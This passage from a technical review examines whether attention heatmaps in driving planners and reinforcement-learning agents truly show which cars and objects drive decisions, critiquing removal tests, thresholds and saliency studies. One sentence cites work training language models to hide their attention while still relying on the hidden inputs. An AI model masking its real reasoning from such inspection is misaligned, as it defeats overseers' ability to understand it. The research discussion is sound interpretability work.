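Here $\Delta v_o$ is the change in planned speed when the object is removed, and $ADE_o$ is the average distance between the original path points and the new ones. The object is relevant if $R_o$ is greater than 1.

The two denominators are noise floors. PlanT 2.0's plan depends slightly on the order of the objects in its input, although that order carries no information. The researchers measured how much reordering alone changed the plan and set the floors at the 99th percentile of these changes, which was 2.0 m/s for speed and 1.5 m for the path. If removing a car raises the planned speed from 4 to 9 m/s and moves the path by 0.3 m on average, the two ratios are 2.5 and 0.2. The car's relevance is the larger ratio, 2.5, so it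 counts as relevant.

PlanT 2.0 has eight layers with eight heads each, and the study combines their attention weights in three ways. "Last" averages the heads of the last layer, and "Sum" adds up all heads in all layers, as Renz and colleagues did. "Rollout" multiplies the layers' attention matrices together. An object's attention score is its combined weight, summed over the two waypoints that set the speed and all the path points.

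Lusvarghi and Gozalvez decide which objects are relevant by looking for a sharp drop in the scores. They rank the objects from highest to lowest score and divide each score by the next one down. At the first ratio above a threshold β, they classify the higher-scoring object in that pair, and every object ranked above it, as relevant. For example, scores of 50, 42, 15 and 14 give ratios of 1.19, 2.80 and 1.07. If β is 1.1, only the top object counts as relevant. If β is 2.0, the top two do, and if it is 3.0, none does.

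The researchers report recall, the fraction of relevant objects that the attention scores identified, and precision, the fraction of identified objects that were relevant. "Last" had the lowest recall and precision at every threshold, which counts against the common practice of drawing only the last layer. "Sum" found more of the relevant objects, while "Rollout" identified fewer irrelevant ones. The researchers suggest that multiplying the layers favours objects with high weights throughout the network, whereas adding them also finds objects that matter in only a few heads.

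They split the "Sum" results by road type. "Multi-lane" means more than one lane in each direction, and an intersection scene is one where the ego car is approaching an intersection and is within 50 metres of its centre.

| Measure | Single-lane, straight | Multi-lane, straight | Single-lane, intersection | Multi-lane, intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, one relevant object | 98.3% | 90.5% | 85.5% | 85.3% |
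| Recall, two relevant objects | No such scenes | 48.6% | 48.1% | 47.6% |
| Precision, one object identified | 27.9% | 25.1% | 52.0% | 50.9% |
| Precision, two objects identified | 25.8% | 18.5% | 49.4% | 47.3% |

The recall figures use β = 1.1 and the precision figures use β = 2.0, because these thresholds gave the best value of each. No single threshold gives both values, so the table somewhat overstates how well attention performs.

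The study also gives examples of individual mistakes. In one scene, slow cars block both lanes and force the ego car to slow down, but the attention score identifies only the car in the ego car's own lane. In another, attention is highest on a car leaving the intersection ahead, and the score misses a car crossing the ego car's path.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez also compare how sharply the two measures separate relevant objects from irrelevant ones. They divide each relevant object's score by the average score of the irrelevant objects in the same scene. At the high end, this ratio is about ten times larger for the removal measure than for attention. This is a weak argument against attention, because they define irrelevant objects as those whose removal changes little, so the removal measure is almost bound to score them low. The researchers more or less acknowledge this.

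### Why so many highlighted cars had no effect

Precision was low on straight roads even when one car clearly stood out. When β is 2.0 and the rule identifies a single object, that object's attention score is more than twice the next highest. Yet on single-lane straight roads, removing that object changed the plan by more than the noise floor only 27.9% of the time.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suspect that this comes from the expert's car-following rule. PDM-Lite sets its speed from the distance and relative speed of whatever is ahead, so attending to the car ahead helps a planner imitate it. But if that car is far away or moving faster, it may not affect the planned speed. This resembles the roadside trees in Kim and Canny's study. The planner may need to process the car to determine that it can be ignored, and removing the car in a test will then have no effect.

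The figures also suggest that attention rarely picks the wrong car on these roads. No single-lane straight scene in the data had more than one relevant object, and when there was one, the attention score found it 98.3% of the time. Most of the false alarms must therefore come from scenes with no relevant object. If 280 of 1,000 single-lane straight scenes contained a relevant car, and it was always the one ahead, a rule that always chose the car ahead would have 100% recall and 28% precision, almost the same as the attention score.

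This suggests two ways to improve the test. One is to report how often each type of scene contains a relevant object, since precision depends heavily on this. Precision is probably higher at intersections mainly because more objects there affect the plan, which is also Lusvarghi and Gozalvez's explanation. The other is to include a simple baseline, such as always selecting the nearest car in the ego car's lane. Renz and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues both compared attention with distance, but this study compares the three attention scores only with one another. Without a baseline, we can't tell whether a recall of 98.3% reflects anything more than a tendency to attend to the car ahead.

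### Why recall is about half with two relevant objects

When two objects are relevant, recall falls to between 47.6% and 48.6%. The paper interprets this as a limited ability to identify several relevant objects, but the threshold rule may be largely responsible. With β at 1.1, the rule stops at the first drop in score of more than about 10%, so it identifies only one object unless the top two scores are nearly equal. If it identifies only one object in a scene with two relevant ones, recall cannot exceed 50%.

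All three figures are just below that limit, as we would expect if attention nearly always ranked a relevant object first and the rule then stopped. The other relevant object might have ranked second or tenth. In the example above, scores of 50 and 42 are both far above 15, but with β at 1.1 the rule discards the object with 42.

A better test would check how often the two relevant objects have the two highest scores. Average precision would also work, because it evaluates the whole ranking and needs no threshold. If attention did well on these measures, the problem would be how to choose the number of objects to highlight, and a better rule could probably improve that.

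The way the study adds up attention could also distort the ranking. Each score sums attention from two waypoint tokens and 20 path tokens, weighted equally, so the path tokens can outweigh the waypoint tokens, which set the speed. Suppose the car ahead receives 0.40 from each waypoint token and 0.05 from each path token, for a total of 1.8. A parked car at the roadside receives 0.05 and 0.10, for a total of 2.1. The parked car ranks higher, even though the waypoint tokens give the car ahead eight times as much attention. The removal measure instead keeps the effects on speed and path separate and takes the larger one. A fairer test would compare attention from the waypoint tokens with changes in speed, and attention from the path tokens with changes in the path.

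### Effects below the noise floor

Removal experiments need a noise floor because their results can vary widely between random seeds. *What Do They See?* (Panda, Maia and colleagues, 2026) edited single objects out of front-camera images and measured the effect on Alpamayo 1, a driving model that combines images and text and samples its paths at random. It ranked the objects in each scene by effect and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. Only 5.7% of objects kept exactly the same rank, and fewer than 40% of those in the top three stayed there. A study that compared attention with a ranking from a single seed would mostly be comparing it with noise.

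But the floors in the PlanT 2.0 study are high enough to hide effects that matter on the road. The speed floor is 2.0 m/s, or about 7 km/h, so a pedestrian who makes the planner slow down by 6 km/h would count as irrelevant. So would a cyclist who makes it move its whole path one metre to the side.

Even cancelling a lane change can alter the path by less than the floor. Suppose the planner would move 3.5 metres to the left, starting after 5 metres and finishing at 20 metres, but removing a slow car ahead cancels the move. The 20 path points would shift by an average of 1.4 metres, which is below the floor of 1.5 metres. Unless the planned speed also changed enough, the slow car would count as irrelevant even though the planner was about to overtake it.

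If attention highlights any of these objects, it counts as a false alarm. Lower floors would probably raise precision, but they might also reduce recall because there would be more relevant objects to find. The researchers could lower the floors without letting in more noise by averaging the plan over many random object orders, both before and after each removal. Averaging over 25 orders would cut the random variation to about a fifth if the errors were independent. Reporting results for several floors would be simpler, and would show how much of the low precision comes from the choice of floor.

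### Cars that matter only together

Removing one object at a time can also miss objects that matter only as a group, such as two stationary cars in a queue ahead. If either car is removed, the planner still has to stop for the other, so the planned speed may change by less than the noise floor. Neither car is then relevant by the study's definition, and a heatmap that highlighted the nearer one would count as wrong.

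PlanT 2.0 may well respond to other objects in this way. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones behind a construction sign, the planner did not react to the sign alone and no longer steered around the obstacle. They removed the cones together, so the test doesn't show what a single cone contributes. If a few cones are enough to trigger the reaction, removing any one cone would change little, and each would appear irrelevant.

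Testing pairs of objects would catch many of these cases and is practical for an object-level planner. A scene with 10 objects has 45 pairs. The original PlanT needs about 11 milliseconds to produce a plan, so at that speed, testing every pair would take half a second per scene and about 11 hours for 80,000 scenes. There would soon be too many larger groups to test them all, but one could at least test obvious ones, such as a queue of cars or a row of cones.

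### Shortcuts in the planner

All of the PlanT 2.0 results come from one model, and Gerstenecker and colleagues found that it had learned some odd behaviors. When they moved the construction site to the opposite lane, the planner still swerved as if the obstacle were in its own lane. When they placed the ego car close to an obstacle, the planner repeated the kind of lane change found in its training data instead of steering more sharply, and its path led to a collision.

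The planner also uses the ego car's rotation as a cue. PDM-Lite starts to pull out around an obstacle only when the road is clear, so in the training data a car that has begun to turn can safely continue. In four scenarios with oncoming traffic, Gerstenecker and colleagues rotated the ego car by hand. At around 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed, as though the oncoming cars weren't there. If attention stayed on those cars, the heatmap would wrongly suggest that the planner was still taking them into account. They didn't compare these tests with attention, so it's unclear whether attention does stay on the cars.

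A removal test would detect that the oncoming cars no longer mattered, but testing only objects wouldn't reveal that the planner was relying on rotation instead. The speed limit causes a similar problem. When the researchers raised it, the planned stopping point moved closer to a crossing pedestrian, apparently because the planner treated the ego car as moving faster. The speed limit, route and road map have their own tokens in PlanT 2.0, but the comparison by Lusvarghi and Gozalvez ranks only objects, so it can't show how attention to an object compares with attention to these other inputs, or how much these inputs change the plan.

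An object can also change the plan for a bad reason. In one CARLA scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the ego car. PlanT 2.0 slows down before the parked car has moved, and the researchers think it recognises the arrangement of parked cars, which is unique to this scenario. Removing one of those cars might change the plan even if that car would never have pulled out. Attention to that car would then count as correct by the removal measure, although a person looking at the heatmap would probably think the attention was misplaced.

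*Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) found this kind of reliance in SparseDrive, another imitation-trained planner. The study removed each road user in turn and flagged 150 that influenced the plan but should have been irrelevant. Their average influence was 0.056, compared with 0.041 for the 64 that should have mattered. Another 3,151 irrelevant road users had almost no effect, averaging 0.005. SparseDrive uses a fast form of attention that doesn't expose its weights, so the study couldn't check whether attention also fell on the 150. A faithful heatmap would have to highlight them, and someone judging it by common sense would probably think it was wrong.

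## What has been shown about reinforcement-learning agents in particular?

Researchers have drawn attention heatmaps for several driving policies trained by reinforcement learning, but they have mostly interpreted them without testing them. The available experiments come from Atari video games. Some found that a highlighted object affected the agent's actions, while others found that an obvious explanation of the heatmap was wrong or unsupported.

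### Attention in two left turns

Kargar and Kyrki show their policy's attention in two left turns at intersections without traffic lights, one a four-way intersection and the other a T-intersection. They trained the policy in a simulated city with 30 other cars. Its reward was the distance travelled in metres, minus 100 for a collision. At the T-intersection, attention is first on the car ahead and then moves to an approaching car that is about to turn left. The ego car waits for that car to pass and then turns.

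This fits the claim that the ego car waits because of the other car. It also fits a simpler explanation, that attention follows whichever car is nearest the ego car's path while something else, such as the ego car's position in the intersection, determines when the ego car goes. Two scenes aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The network has 12 layers with 6 heads each, and the paper doesn't say which of them the heatmaps show.

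The policy's attention to cars may come from pre-training rather than from driving. Its transformer was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, before it was trained on the driving task. It may already have tended to highlight distinct objects, and cars are the most distinct objects in a plain bird's-eye image. Kargar and Kyrki could check this with another version they already have, which used smaller patches and no pre-training. It crashed in 11 of 200 runs, compared with 10 for the pre-trained version. If its attention moved between cars in the same way, pre-training would be an unlikely explanation.

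### A causal graph without actions

Wan, Li and Kusari (2024), in *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making*, studied lane changes on a simulated three-lane motorway. Their policy has two attention heads and uses Leurent and Mercat's design, in which only the ego car has a query. The input covers the ego car and six neighbours, one ahead and one behind in each of the left, current and right lanes. They first trained the policy to imitate another reinforcement-learning policy without an attention layer, then trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

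One figure shows the attention weights during a single lane change to the left. The weight on the leading car in the left lane rises as the ego car prepares to move and peaks during the manoeuvre. The weight on the car ahead in the current lane falls. The researchers also pool data from the ten seconds before each lane change and find that the leading car in the target lane tends to receive more weight when it is closer.

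Wan and colleagues accept that attention weights alone don't show why a policy acted. They therefore apply Iterative Causal Discovery, a method that infers possible causal links from statistical dependence, and conclude that the ego car's action depends causally on the vehicles in the target lane. The method starts from a matrix $A$ of attention weights and computes correlations between vehicles:

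$$K=AA^{\top},\qquad \rho_{ij}=\frac{K_{ij}}{\sqrt{K_{ii}K_{jj}}}$$

It then tests which vehicles remain related after accounting for the others. The calculation doesn't include steering or throttle, so it can't show what caused them. The "ego vehicle" in the resulting graph seems to be the weight on the ego car's own token, and a link to the left leader means the two weights vary together. Some of this dependence may come from the softmax, which makes the weights sum to one. If an approaching truck takes weight away from two other cars, their weights fall together even though neither car has affected the other.

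The timing in the plotted lane change doesn't show that attention caused the decision either. The policy may have begun to change lanes for another reason, such as a slow car ahead, and moving towards the left lane may then have raised the attention weight on the car there.

### Does reward training spread attention?

Huynh and Nguyen (2024), in *SoftCTRL*, compare attention in imitation-trained and reward-trained policies. They trained the policies on about 100 hours of recorded driving in Palo Alto and plotted the attention from the ego car to 81 elements: the ego car, 30 other road users, 30 lanes and 20 crosswalks. The imitation-trained policy attends almost exclusively to the ego car's recent movement, while the reward-trained policies also attend to other road users, lanes and crosswalks. Huynh and Nguyen suggest that imitation taught the policy a shortcut, continuing the ego car's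 past motion, and that broader attention makes the reward-trained policies more trustworthy.

The shortcut is plausible, since Diffusion Planner seems to have learned something similar. But the heatmaps cover only 30 frames of one scene, and they might only show attention that is spread more evenly. Because 80 of the 81 elements are not the ego car, anything that makes attention more even will move weight onto the surroundings. Perfectly even attention would put 99% of the weight on the surroundings, even if the policy made no use of them.

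The training set-up also makes the comparison hard to interpret. All the reward-trained policies started from a transformer already trained by imitation, and the PPO policy worked best when the researchers kept this transformer frozen. Reward training can't change the attention weights that a frozen transformer gives for a particular input. If the frozen PPO policy's heatmap differs from that of the imitation policy it started from, the two policies must have received different inputs, perhaps because they drove to different positions. The other reward-trained policies use separate transformers for choosing actions and for predicting future reward, and the figure doesn't indicate which one it shows.

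The driving results don't support a simple link between broad attention and trustworthiness. Huynh and Nguyen counted collisions and departures of more than 4 metres from the recorded path over 100 test scenes, and one scene could count more than once. The imitation policy had 34 such failures and their combined method had 28, but a reward-trained policy without their added imitation term had 48 and the PPO policy had 154. If all the reward-trained policies have broad attention, as the paper says, then two policies with broad attention failed more often than the imitation policy.

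A direct test would remove the ego car's past motion from each policy's input, separately remove the other road users, and compare how much each removal changes the policy's action. If Huynh and Nguyen are right, the imitation policy's action should change mostly when the ego car's past motion is removed, and the reward-trained policies' actions should change more when the other road users are removed.

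### An attention bottleneck in Atari games

*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) describes a game-playing agent that can use the screen only through attention. A convolutional network turns the screen into a 27-by-20 grid of cells. Each of four attention heads compares a query with every cell and returns one weighted sum of the cells' values. The network chooses an action from these sums, the queries, and the previous action and reward. Unlike Leurent and Mercat's policy, the agent has no skip connection that lets the current observation bypass the attention layer. But each cell also contains information from neighbouring cells and earlier frames, so high attention on a cell doesn't show exactly where or when the information originated.

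One of the games is Enduro, in which the player drives a racing car and overtakes others. Mott and colleagues report that one head scans the horizon for cars and then tracks them. Another attends to the road just ahead of the player, and a third mostly follows the player's car and the score. To support these descriptions, they split each match between a query and a cell into a "what" part, which depends on the image, and a "where" part, which depends only on position. This helps explain how the weights arise, but it doesn't show how they affect the driving. The figure covers ten frames.

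The Enduro scores don't show whether the head that tracks cars is important. On a scale where 100% is human performance, the agent scored 275.0%, and so did a network without the attention bottleneck. In another comparison, an agent whose queries stayed the same throughout the game scored 274.8%, against 274.7% for the normal design. All of them probably reached a ceiling in this game. The agent with fixed queries scored much lower in most of the other games in that comparison.

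The researchers tested the link between attention and action in another game, Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine and shoots at fish and enemies. They pasted a fish into the image so that it came from the left at the start of an episode, which never happens in training. The agent attended to it, moved towards it and fired. The fish existed only in the image, so the shot couldn't destroy it. The agent turned away, then turned back and fired again.

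The fish was the only thing the researchers changed, so it very probably caused the shots. But an agent without attention might also have reacted to it, so the reaction alone doesn't validate the heatmap. A more informative test would insert many fish, including some that received little attention, and check whether the agent ignored those. The paper shows one sequence with an inserted fish and no similar test with a car in Enduro.

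Mott and colleagues also tested the weights themselves. In each head, they set every weight below a tenth of the highest one to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to one. They then let the agent play each of four games 15 times:

| Game | Score as a percentage of the normal score |
|---|---|
| Breakout | 88 ± 11 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 89 ± 13 |
| Seaquest | 116 ± 29 |
| Space Invaders | 98 ± 12 |

They conclude that the agent mostly uses the regions with high attention. The results are consistent with that, although the uncertainties are large enough to hide a loss of about 20% in Breakout or Ms. Pac-Man. The test removes only the dim regions, so it doesn't show which of the bright ones the agent needs. A driving heatmap raises that question when several cars stand out.

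### How often do researchers test their explanations?

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed how researchers use saliency maps to explain reinforcement-learning agents. A saliency map is any map of how important the parts of an input are, and the survey covered four kinds. Jacobian maps use gradients, perturbation maps blur small regions, object maps mask whole objects, and attention maps show attention weights. Among 90 papers that cited these methods, the researchers found 46 claims in 11 papers, all about Atari games:

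| Kind of map | Claims tested by experiment | Claims that explain behaviour | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Object | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Perturbation | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| Jacobian | 0 | 19 | 21 |
| All four kinds | 3 | 40 | 46 |

All the claims treat bright areas as showing the agent's focus, and 40 also explain the agent's behaviour. Only three, or 7%, come with an experiment. In one of these, an object map suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions instead of looking for pellets. The agent's developers placed an extra pellet next to a path it had taken in training. The agent did not eat the pellet, which supported the explanation.

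The untested claims include several about cars. One is that an agent playing Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, correctly ignores distant cars and focuses on more dangerous ones. Another is Mott and colleagues' claim about the Enduro heads. The zero for attention maps is slightly too strict, because the fish experiment bears on Mott and colleagues' general claim that the agent attends to relevant objects. But no experiment tested the specific explanations, such as the one about opponent cars.

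Atrey and colleagues point out that some of the claims are too vague to test, though they don't count how many. One describes a diver in Seaquest as "noticed in the saliency map but misunderstood as an enemy". It isn't clear what observation would show that the agent had not misunderstood the diver. They recommend that researchers state which object is salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and what behaviour should result. For a driving policy, one could write that the oncoming car is salient, that the policy has learned to recognise when that car blocks a turn, and that the ego car will therefore wait. A researcher could then move the oncoming car out of the way and see whether the ego car still waits.

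### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Atrey and colleagues tested three explanations of this kind using versions of Breakout and Amidar that let them change the game state directly. When they move an enemy, the program redraws the whole screen correctly, whereas blurring or masking pixels can produce images that never occur in play. The agents were convolutional networks without attention layers, so the results concern Jacobian, perturbation and object maps. For attention heatmaps, they are only a reason for caution.

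In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The maps often highlight a gap in the wall, and researchers had inferred that agents learn to aim at such "tunnels". Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, which left the tunnel intact. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the tunnel should have stayed about as salient in its new position. Instead, it became less salient when moved left and more salient when moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

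This result is evidence against the idea that the map shows a general concept of a tunnel. It is weaker evidence about whether the agent aims at tunnels, because the experiment measured how the map changed, not where the agent sent the ball. The agent might still aim at some tunnels without representing them all in the same way.

Heatmaps of agents playing Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, often highlight the score display as strongly as the player's own character, possibly because the agent uses the score to track its progress along a memorised route. The researchers reset the displayed score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, fixed it for the whole game, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, mostly because it died early. But the brightness of the score display on the heatmaps still varied over time much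 as it had in the unmodified game.

The paper presents this as evidence that saliency doesn't determine behaviour. For object maps, the four correlations between changes in saliency and changes in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. Only one of them is statistically significant according to the text, but three are according to the paper's table. This discrepancy doesn't alter the conclusion much, because all four correlations are small.

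However, the map correctly highlighted the score as important, since changing the score changed how well the agent played. The map couldn't show how the agent used the score or which change would harm its play the most. An attention heatmap could likewise highlight a car that matters without showing whether the policy responds to the car's speed, its position or just its presence.

In their last case study, on Amidar, Atrey and colleagues report no correlation between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency in any of the three kinds of map. They measured both in 1,000 frames and then moved enemies closer or further away. Enemies had seemed to become more salient as they approached the player, which would suggest that the agent watches nearby enemies to avoid them.

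In frames from normal play, the perturbation maps showed all five enemies as somewhat more salient when they were closer, with correlations between distance and salience of −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, this relation mostly disappeared. In the object maps, the correlations after these moves were between −0.06 and 0.04. Something else that varies with distance during normal play probably explains the original pattern.

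Leurent and Mercat observed that attention on a car tends to grow as it comes closer, and Wan and colleagues found a relation between attention weight and distance. Neither result comes from moving one car while holding the others still. In ordinary traffic, a car that comes closer often also changes its speed or heading, so the weight may depend on one of those.

### Choosing an action and predicting reward

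Many reinforcement-learning networks have two outputs: a policy that chooses actions and a value estimate that predicts future reward. The value estimate helps with training but doesn't choose actions. If both outputs use the same attention layer, as in the Atari agents of Mott and colleagues, a head may attend to a car because the car helps predict reward.

Mott and colleagues found signs of such a division in Ms. Pac-Man. They blurred one point of the image at a time and measured the effect on each output. Blurring the area around Ms. Pac-Man, which matched where one head attended, mainly changed the policy. The value estimate changed when they blurred paths further ahead, which matched another head's attention. The paper illustrates this with a few images, so it isn't clear how consistent the division is. Still, the result shows that averaging the heads could mix attention that affects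 the action with attention that mainly affects the value estimate.

Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the policy and value outputs separate attention masks. Each mask assigns every region a number between 0 and 1, and these numbers needn't sum to one. In Ms. Pac-Man, the policy mask highlights the area around the player and then pellets the player later collects. The value mask covers the whole screen at the start and shrinks as pellets disappear and less reward remains. Separate masks in a driving policy would at least show which output a heatmap belongs to.

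The distinction also matters for policies that estimate the future reward of each action and choose the one with the highest estimate, such as those of Leurent and Mercat and of Kargar and Kyrki. Suppose a policy's estimates for "slower", "same speed" and "faster" are 8, 9 and 10. If a traffic jam far ahead lowered all three by 5, the policy would still choose "faster". If a cyclist lowered only the estimate for "faster", from 10 to 8.5, the policy would switch to "same speed". A heatmap that highlighted the jam more than the cyclist could correctly show which had the larger effect on expected reward while explaining the choice of action poorly.

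Ziyu Wang and colleagues built a network with one part that estimates the overall value of a situation and another that estimates the differences between actions. From Jacobian maps for the racing game Enduro, they concluded that the value part attends to the road, while the other part responds only when cars are immediately in front. This would make sense, since a car matters most to the choice of action when a collision is close, but the survey by Atrey and colleagues lists the claim as untested.

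### When the policy changes what it sees

A policy's actions affect what it observes later, so two policies can differ in average attention even if they would weigh the same scene the same way. For example, a cautious policy that stays far behind other cars will have fewer of them nearby. If attention on a car increases as the car gets closer, this policy's average share of attention on cars will be lower, possibly only because of where it drives.

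*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by measuring an agent on the same inputs throughout training, so any change in the measured shares must come from the network. The paper uses relevance maps, which trace the output back to the input, instead of attention weights, but keeping the inputs fixed would work equally well for attention. It also recommends comparing the maps with behavioural tests, because the maps alone can't establish that an agent uses a feature.

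The same feedback makes removal tests harder to interpret over a whole drive. Removing a car may make the policy speed up slightly and reach the next intersection at a different time, in different traffic. A crash at that intersection wouldn't show that the removed car had mattered to the policy's decision there. It is best to measure the immediate change in the action first, then run both versions onward from the same starting point to see the later consequences.

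### Cues that happen to go with reward

Huynh and Nguyen expect reward training to teach a policy what its actions cause. They have some reason to, since a policy that tries different actions can discover that a cue is useless, whereas a recording shows only what the expert did. But training corrects a false cue only if the policy encounters situations where following it lowers its reward. The Amidar agent was trained by reinforcement learning and still came to depend on the score shown at the edge of the screen, presumably because the same scores kept appearing at the same points in the game.

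Cars could similarly be confounded with other cues. If a simulator placed crossing traffic at every intersection with a stop line and nowhere else, a policy could learn to slow down for the stop line. It might still attend to the cars, for example because they help predict future reward. The heatmap would then seem to show that the policy slows down for cars, and the error would go unnoticed until the policy met crossing traffic at an intersection without a stop line.

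Benabdelouahad and colleagues found that policies trained with different rewards differ in how much attention they give to other road users. This makes it more important to check whether the extra attention changes the driving. A penalty for near-collisions could teach a policy to react to other cars earlier, or it could mainly improve the prediction of when the penalty will come.

### The missing removal test

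We found no study that removes cars from the input of a reward-trained driving policy and compares the effect with the policy's attention, although one may exist. The removal results for PlanT 2.0 are a poor substitute because many of its false alarms may come from imitating an expert that sets its speed by the car ahead. A reward-trained policy has no such expert to copy, so its attention could be either more or less precise in picking out relevant cars.

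The test would be fairly easy to run on the policies described here. In Wan and colleagues' motorway policy, each vehicle has an input that records whether it is present, so researchers could remove a neighbour using the kind of input the network was trained on. Removing each of six neighbours in turn would take at most six extra calculations per moment. For Kargar and Kyrki's policy, researchers could redraw the bird's-eye image without one car and see whether the command changes from "stop" to "go".

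## Can a policy be built or trained so that its heatmap can be trusted?

A policy can, to some extent, be built or trained so that its heatmap can be trusted. If the controller receives only what the attention layer selects, the heatmap reliably shows what the controller did not receive. Researchers have trained attention to fall on cars and other chosen objects, which makes heatmaps easier to read and often improves driving. But after such training, a high share of attention on cars is weaker evidence about the policy, because the attention was trained to fall there.

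### A controller that receives only ten positions

*Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020) introduced AttentionAgent, which plays CarRacing, a simple game in which one car follows a winding track. AttentionAgent was trained on reward with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many versions of the network's parameters and moves towards those that score best. Ordinary gradient-based training doesn't suit this network because picking the top ten image patches is an all-or-nothing step.

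The network shrinks each frame to 96 by 96 pixels, cuts it into 529 overlapping patches, and computes an attention weight from every patch to every patch, including itself. The weights from each patch sum to one, so Tang and colleagues describe them as a vote divided among all the patches. The network adds up the weights each patch receives, keeps the ten patches with the highest totals, and passes the coordinates of their centres to a small controller with a memory. The controller therefore gets 20 numbers per frame, but not the contents of any patch, even the selected ones.

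This was enough to average 914 points over 100 runs, where 900 counts as solving the game. The selected patches are mostly on the edge of the road, and they shift to the turns before the car changes direction.

AttentionAgent's design guarantees that if the ten selected positions stay the same, nothing in the other 519 patches can change the action in that frame. Its controller has a memory, so positions from earlier frames also matter, and a heatmap of a single frame is incomplete. A record of the selected positions in every frame so far would contain everything the controller had received. The attention bottleneck in Mott and colleagues' Atari agent is looser, because its weighted sums include a little of every cell.

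### Patches outside the top ten still vote

The guarantee doesn't cover how the ten positions are chosen. In this invented example with four patches, the network keeps only the one with the most votes:

| Voting patch | Left edge | Right edge | Tarmac | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left edge | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Right edge | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tarmac | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Grass | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
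| **Total** | **1.6** | **1.4** | **0.5** | **0.5** |

The left edge has the higher total. Suppose the grass changes colour, and the only effect is that the grass now gives 0.1 to the left edge and 0.6 to the right edge. The totals become 1.3 and 1.7. The right edge's total is now higher, so the car may steer differently, even though the grass never appears in the heatmap.

Tang and colleagues tested how much such changes matter by altering the game without retraining AttentionAgent. It scored 866 with altered road and grass colours (a conventional reinforcement-learning agent scored 505), 900 with black bars at the sides of the screen (against 615), and 898 with a red blob in the background (against 855). So AttentionAgent's vote was fairly stable under these changes, though the researchers acknowledge choosing changes that suit attention-based methods. When they replaced the grass with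 online videos, the agent attended to a cat instead of the road.

The most instructive failure came from agents that Tang and colleagues trained from scratch with random noise as the background. These agents selected only patches of noise, never the road, yet they averaged 577 points with ten patches and 660 with 20. The researchers call this a noise-avoiding policy. Presumably, the selected patches mark where the road isn't, and the controller steers into the gap. The heatmap correctly shows which patches the network selected, but a reader would probably conclude that the agent ignores the road.

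Similarly, if a car hid part of the road's edge, the patches there might drop out of the top ten, and the new set of positions could make the controller slow down even though no selected patch was on the car. CarRacing has no other traffic, so these experiments couldn't test this.

### Training attention towards chosen objects

Porres and colleagues left the architecture of their imitation-trained policy, CIL++, unchanged and added a training target for its attention. The target comes from their simulator masks, which cover traffic lights, lane markings and road borders as well as cars. The masks extend up to 20 metres in towns with single-lane roads and 40 metres in towns with multi-lane roads. The researchers shrank each mask to the size of the attention grid and rescaled it to sum to one. If $m_j$ is the mask's value in cell $j$ and $a_j$ is the last layer's attention weight there, averaged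 over heads and queries, the added loss is essentially

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}}=\sum_j m_j\log\frac{m_j}{a_j}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when attention matches the mask. For example, if the mask is split equally between two cells that receive 0.4 and 0.3 of the attention, the loss is 0.37, and training pushes both weights towards 0.5. The policy needs the masks only during training.

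The extra loss helped most when there was little driving to imitate. The success rate is the percentage of test routes on which the car reached its destination:

| Training data | Success rate without guidance | Success rate with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 16% | 65% |
| 14 hours | 41% | 79% |
| 55 hours | 70% | 73% |

The last row comes from a larger set of towns and a different test, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. The guided policy also had a better infraction score in that test, 0.70 compared with 0.51 (1 means no infractions). With 14 hours of data and deliberately noisy masks, guidance still gave a success rate of 71%. The researchers repeated the driving tests three times, which captures variation in traffic but not between training runs.

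They also tried multiplying the camera image by the mask, so that the policy sees only the chosen objects. This reached 66% with 14 hours of data. The guarantee is more like AttentionAgent's and has a similar gap. A second network has to predict the mask while the car drives, and because that network sees the whole image, a pixel that the mask hides can still affect which pixels the policy sees.

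### Why a high share on cars stops being evidence

Suppose a mask highlights 30 grid cells, 12 on cars and 18 on lane markings and road borders. If the guided policy meets its target exactly, 40% of its attention is on cars. Anyone could calculate that figure from the mask alone, so measuring it in the policy confirms that training worked as intended but doesn't show how the cars affect the policy's decisions.

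The loss also controls only the last layer's attention weights. The policy could meet the target while the value vectors from the car cells hardly affect its driving, or while the highlighted cells hold information from elsewhere in the image. Because CIL++ averages all its output tokens, a cell with no attention weight can still contribute through a skip connection. Pruthi and colleagues trained language models to hide their attention, and showed that training can move the weights without removing a model's dependence on its inputs.

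In one of the paper's examples, the guided and unguided policies both correctly brake in a scene with a pedestrian, but only the guided policy has a readable heatmap. The unguided policy presumably responded to the pedestrian too. If so, the two policies distribute attention differently but may have braked for the same reason.

The better driving suggests that the guided policy uses the highlighted objects, since a policy that ignored them would be unlikely to improve. But the masks cover several kinds of object, and the improvement could come mostly from greater use of lane markings or traffic lights. Showing that the guided policy relies more on cars than the unguided one requires a separate test, such as removing the same car from both policies' inputs and comparing how much their acceleration changes.

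### Guidance from human gaze

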